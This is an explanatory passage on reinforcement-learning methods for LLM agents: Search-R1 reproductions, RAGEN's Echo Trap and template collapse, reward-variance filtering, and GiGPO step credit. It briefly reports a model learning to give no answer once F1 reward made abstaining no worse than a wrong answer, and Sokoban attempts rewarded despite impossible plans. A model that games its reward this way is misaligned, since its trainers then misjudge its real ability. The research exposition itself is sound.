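*What Broke & Why* (2026), a November guide to reinforcement learning that uses veRL for the same task, still used the published 3B agent as its baseline. Independent teams have had some trouble reproducing the original scores. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.403 at 7B and 0.289 at 3B with the same data and search engine.

They then changed one part of the recipe at a time. Dropping the instruction to reason before each action raised the 7B score to 0.422. With that instruction, the model had sometimes produced more and more empty or repetitive reasoning tags until training collapsed. Replacing exact match with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, lowered the score to 0.391. The model increasingly gave no answer, which scored no lower than a wrong one. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a missing answer and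 0.1 for a missing search fixed this and raised the score to 0.429.

With exact match and the shorter prompt, REINFORCE scored 0.437, GRPO 0.433 and PPO 0.422. PPO's big lead at 7B had disappeared, so it probably came from the original recipe and not from a general advantage for search. GRPO was again unstable and collapsed frequently. PPO searched about twice per question even when one search was enough, while REINFORCE averaged 1.35 searches. The best combination, Search-R1++, reached 0.442 at 7B and 0.331 at 3B. The 3B score is well below the 0.389 already achieved with the format reward in the follow-up, so a model of that size can do better.

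A more serious problem is that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks many of the documents needed to answer the questions. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked it against the supporting documents for HotpotQA and two other collections and found 295,331 missing. Of the 9,000 questions in the paper's training set, 3,321 depended on evidence that no search could find. During Search-R1 training, the model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing. For 831 of them, every attempt was correct, so the group gave GRPO no learning signal. The other 866 groups contained both successes and failures, so the update rewarded whatever searches accompanied a correct answer, even though those searches could not have found the evidence.

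Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and used veRL to retrain Search-R1 and three methods that credit each search separately. Training with the complete collection raised scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, which exceeded the differences between the methods. When they removed the unanswerable questions instead, the two collections gave nearly the same results, so the missing documents are a convincing explanation for the score difference.

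Search-R1's simple reward held up well in this comparison. It had the best average in three of five combinations of model and tool-call format. The format itself mattered more than many algorithmic changes. Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% with the tool-call format it already knew and 42.4% with Search-R1's tags. (These averages cover five test sets and a repaired collection, so they are not comparable with the earlier scores.)

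The same study tested whether training had made the model better at writing queries. At each step of a trained model's attempt, the researchers gave the search history to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. The Search-R1 model's queries retrieved 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's queries. The trained model repeated itself less, with 4.2% of its results overlapping earlier ones, compared with 7.9% for the untrained model. Search training may therefore help mainly by teaching a model when to look further and how to use what it finds, while its queries get slightly worse.

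## Training collapse and credit for single steps: RAGEN and GiGPO

Search-R1's reward could collapse under GRPO even though each attempt took only a few actions. To study such failures with little compute, Wang and colleagues used RAGEN to train small models, mostly on games. Their training method, StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization), applies PPO or GRPO to whole trajectories.

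### RAGEN's four environments

- **Bandit** is a single choice between two options with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it usually loses but pays more on average.
- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. The player cannot pull the box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
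- **Frozen Lake** is a walk across a slippery grid with holes in it. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a written request.

Wang and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the three games and the 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop. Each training step used 8 starting positions, with 16 attempts of up to 5 turns from each.

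After reinforcement learning, the 0.5B model solved only about a fifth of the Sokoban and Frozen Lake tasks. Supervised training on 1,000 solutions from a search program reached 74.6% on Sokoban, compared with 20.3% for reinforcement learning, so the puzzle was learnable. On Frozen Lake the two methods were nearly equal, at 23% and 21.8%.

### The Echo Trap

In Bandit and Sokoban, scores rose and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later than GRPO in both. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, probably because random moves make it hard for PPO's critic to predict the reward. Both algorithms did well on WebShop.

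Early in Bandit training, the model gave various reasons for preferring a dragon or a phoenix. By step 150, it kept stating its "initial intention" to pick Dragon and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. Training reinforces wording that happened to accompany a reward, so the attempts become more alike and the next update has fewer differences to compare. Dragon is the better choice, so the repetition did not lower the reward here. Bandit has only one turn, so the trap can also occur in single-turn training.

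The spread of rewards within a group can give an early warning of collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, it fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not drop until step 90. In Bandit, it reached its lowest point around step 70, and the reward peaked at step 120. But in Sokoban both fell near step 10, so there was no advance warning. Spikes in the gradient norm came later, and training rarely recovered from them.

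The paper's experiments generally did not use a response mask to exclude environment tokens, according to RAGEN's *Updates* (2025), so the trainer also updated the model on the games' replies. This may have caused some of the collapse in Sokoban and Frozen Lake, but it cannot explain much in Bandit, where the attempt ends after the model's only turn. The paper's appendix on optimization methods reports that masking these tokens improved a Sokoban run, and RAGEN made masking the default in May 2025 because it improved stability.

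### Choosing what to train on

The stabilized version, StarPO-S, trains only on the starting positions whose attempts earned the most varied rewards. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the positions delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. The default keeps 25%, or two positions out of eight. StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28.

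Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on a fresh batch of attempts for every update learned faster and did better on related tasks than models that reused each batch for 5 or 10 updates. This is consistent with the good results of asynchronous training, which can use each slightly old attempt just once instead of training on it repeatedly.

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more starting positions also helped, up to a point. Models trained on Sokoban scored 21.5% on Frozen Lake with four attempts per position, 18.0% with 32, and 12.5% with one. Each test used only 256 tasks, so the gap between 21.5% and 18.0% could be due to chance.

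During Sokoban training, the model's reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90. A model trained without any reasoning did about as well on Sokoban (20.7% against 21.5%), so the longer reasoning may have been mostly useless there. In Bandit, however, reasoning raised the score on unfamiliar pairs of names from 81% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning shrank because the reward depends only on the outcome. For example, one Sokoban attempt succeeded, and so was rewarded, even though the model planned to "push the target", which is impossible.

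### RAGEN-2: varied reasoning that ignores the input

RAGEN's researchers had also monitored entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is. Their follow-up from April 2026 found it misleading. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe *template collapse*, in which the model's reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, then

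H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) measures how much the reasoning varies across all inputs, and H(Z|X) measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

Suppose a model has four stock plans and sees two puzzles equally often. At first it picks evenly between plans A and B for one puzzle and between C and D for the other. H(Z) is 2 bits, made up of 1 bit of mutual information and 1 bit of variety within each puzzle, H(Z|X). Later it picks evenly among all four plans for both puzzles. H(Z) is still 2 bits and H(Z|X) has risen to 2 bits, which looks healthy, but the mutual information has fallen to 0.

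To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers compute the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, it should usually be most probable under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts and a complete collapse, that would happen only 1 time in 64.

Across runs with different settings, one mutual-information measure correlated with task success at +0.39, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. The +0.39 correlation is useful but modest, and some of it may come from the filtering described below, which varied between the runs and tended to raise both mutual information and success. In one Sokoban test, however, training on only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

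Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by comparing the forces in each update. The gradient that comes from the reward has an upper limit:

|g(x)| ≤ C × √Var(R | X = x)

Here Var(R | X = x) is the variance of the rewards for input x, and C is a constant. When all attempts at a puzzle earn similar rewards, this gradient is weak, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term that encourages varied output) stay as strong as before. These two terms then dominate the update and, because they don't depend on what the puzzle requires, gradually reduce the differences between the model's responses to different puzzles.

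The measured gradients fit this account. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward gradient grew with the variance and the other terms stayed flat. The formula does not apply directly to standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The proposed remedy is again to filter prompts by reward variance. The trainer ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the highest ones until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%, so it keeps fewer prompts when only a few are informative. The table shows the best success rates during training, in percent, without and with the filter. MetaMathQA contains mathematics questions that the model can try several times, and Countdown contains arithmetic puzzles.

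| Algorithm and model size | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| PPO, 3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| PPO, 7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| GRPO, 3B | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |

Most of the large gains are on Sokoban, and even there the size of the gain is uncertain. In another comparison with the 3B model, again using 8 puzzles and 16 attempts at each, the result rose from 15.6% to 23.6%, half the gain in the table. Training on 128 different puzzles with one attempt at each also reached 23.6%, without any filter. So the filter may partly make up for training on too few puzzles at a time. It does make steps faster, since fewer attempts enter the update. They took 26–41% less time in the three setups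 that allowed a comparison.

In a more direct test, four models were each trained on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, they scored 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% on Sokoban. This looks more like a single drop between the upper and lower halves than the monotonic decline the paper describes, but it still supports discarding prompts whose rewards barely vary.

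Filtering works badly when the variation comes from luck. The filter's advantage shrank as the researchers made Frozen Lake more random, and it was gone by the time 80% of moves were random. Search-R1's unanswerable questions caused a similar problem, because lucky guesses made some groups look informative.

### verl-agent and GiGPO

A filter can select good groups of attempts, but GRPO still gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Feng and colleagues built verl-agent to train on longer tasks and give credit to individual steps.

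RAGEN keeps the whole history in one growing text. In verl-agent, the model receives a new input at every step, containing the task, the last two observations and actions, the current observation and the available actions. In ALFWorld, the simulated home, this input is limited to 2,048 tokens, even in a 50-step attempt. Each step has its own exact record, so there is no old reasoning to keep or delete. The drawback is that older observations drop out of the input, so by step 7 it no longer shows what was in a cabinet the model opened at step 2.

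GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) starts with the same group of attempts as GRPO and computes an *episode advantage* for each one. It then looks for states that occur more than once, either in different attempts or within the same attempt, and groups the actions the model took from each of them. For every action, it computes a discounted return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.95 in the experiments. A reward therefore counts for 5% less with every step it takes to arrive. The *step advantage* is the action's return minus the average return in its group. GiGPO can also divide both kinds of advantage by their standard deviations. The final advantage is

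A = A(episode) + ω × A(step)

where the weight ω was 1 in all the experiments.

Suppose two attempts reach the same page of search results in WebShop. In one, the model clicks on the wrong item, goes back, clicks on the right item at step 3 and buys it at step 4 for a reward of 1. The wrong click has a return of 0.95³ = 0.857, and the right click has a return of 0.95. In the other attempt, the model clicks on "next page" and never finds the item, so the return is 0. The average of the three is 0.602. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

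| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage | Episode advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.950 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Wrong item | 0.857 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

The wrong item ranks below the right one, but the update still makes clicking it more likely. That click gets more credit than the purchase, which receives only the episode advantage of +0.50 because the model reached that page just once. More attempts would help, since some clicks on the wrong item would end in failure and have a return of 0.

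### What GiGPO gained

Feng and colleagues compared the algorithms with eight attempts per task and three runs of each. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO with division | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO without division | 86.1 | 67.4 |
| 7B, PPO | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
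| 7B, GiGPO with division | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| 7B, GiGPO without division | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO without division beat GRPO by more than 12 percentage points on ALFWorld and more than 9 on WebShop at both 1.5B and 7B. At 7B, PPO was a stronger baseline than GRPO, and the best GiGPO results beat it by 10.4 points on ALFWorld and 6.5 on WebShop. Removing either the step-level or the whole-attempt advantage clearly hurt the 1.5B model, so comparing steps does not replace comparing whole attempts.

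Another WebShop experiment combined GiGPO with methods from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that avoids groups with identical outcomes and raises the upper clipping limit. DAPO alone improved the 1.5B model from 56.8% to 66.1%, almost as much as GiGPO did. The combination reached 75.0%, so selecting informative groups and giving credit to single steps seem to solve different problems.

GiGPO needs no critic and no extra attempts. Grouping the states and computing the step advantages added 0.54 seconds to an iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper gives the cost as less than 0.002%, apparently because someone put a percent sign after a fraction.)

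Newer models now do so well on ALFWorld that it leaves little room to show the benefit of a better algorithm. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 92.4% for Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the benchmark's tasks, and 97.5% when the model first practised reaching states that a random explorer had found. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 85.8% without any training on the tasks.

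### When states do not repeat

GiGPO can compare actions only if states recur. In ALFWorld, over 65% of the distinct states Feng and colleagues recorded occurred more than once. *PGPO* (2026), which proposes a rival algorithm, counted actions and found that 3.2% came from a state that occurred once, while 81.4% belonged to groups of eight or more. The shares differ partly because a frequently visited state counts once in the first method and many times in the second.

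Recurring states are less useful when the attempts become alike. Late in Feng and colleagues' training, most groups contained six to eight actions, about one for each attempt. If all eight attempts take the same action from a state, any difference in their returns comes from later events. *AdaStep* (2026) addresses this by replacing the fixed ω with a separate weight for each state, based on how much of the variation in returns the choice of action explains.

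Exact matching can also group different situations. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping steps with the same observation. In one of Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld examples, the model has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. It visits countertop 1 at step 4, before it has found an egg, and again at step 10 with the heated egg in hand. Both observations have the same text. Matching on this text alone would compare the sensible decision to search elsewhere with the action that completes the task. With a final reward of 1, their returns would be 0.74 and 1, so the earlier decision would look worse just because it came earlier.

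In other environments, too few states match. Two attempts at the Turing question may use slightly different queries and retrieve different passages, after which no states match exactly. GiGPO then adds little to GRPO because the attempts share only their starting state. According to *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), GiGPO needs a function that decides whether two states mean the same thing, which is easy to write for a game but much harder for free text.

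Several newer methods match states less strictly. *STAPO* (2026) uses exact matching for structured observations and text similarity for free text. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merges similar observations into the nodes of a graph and averages their values, so the estimates depend less on a few lucky attempts. *DiDPO* (2026) adapts the state comparison to coding agents.

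*PGPO* tested GiGPO on ALFWorld with a similarity threshold of 0.9, and GiGPO scored 88.0% and 84.8% on the benchmark's two test sets. So GiGPO can work without exact matches, at least in an environment where most states repeat. A looser threshold risks more false matches, because two descriptions of a countertop can be almost identical even if only one includes an egg.
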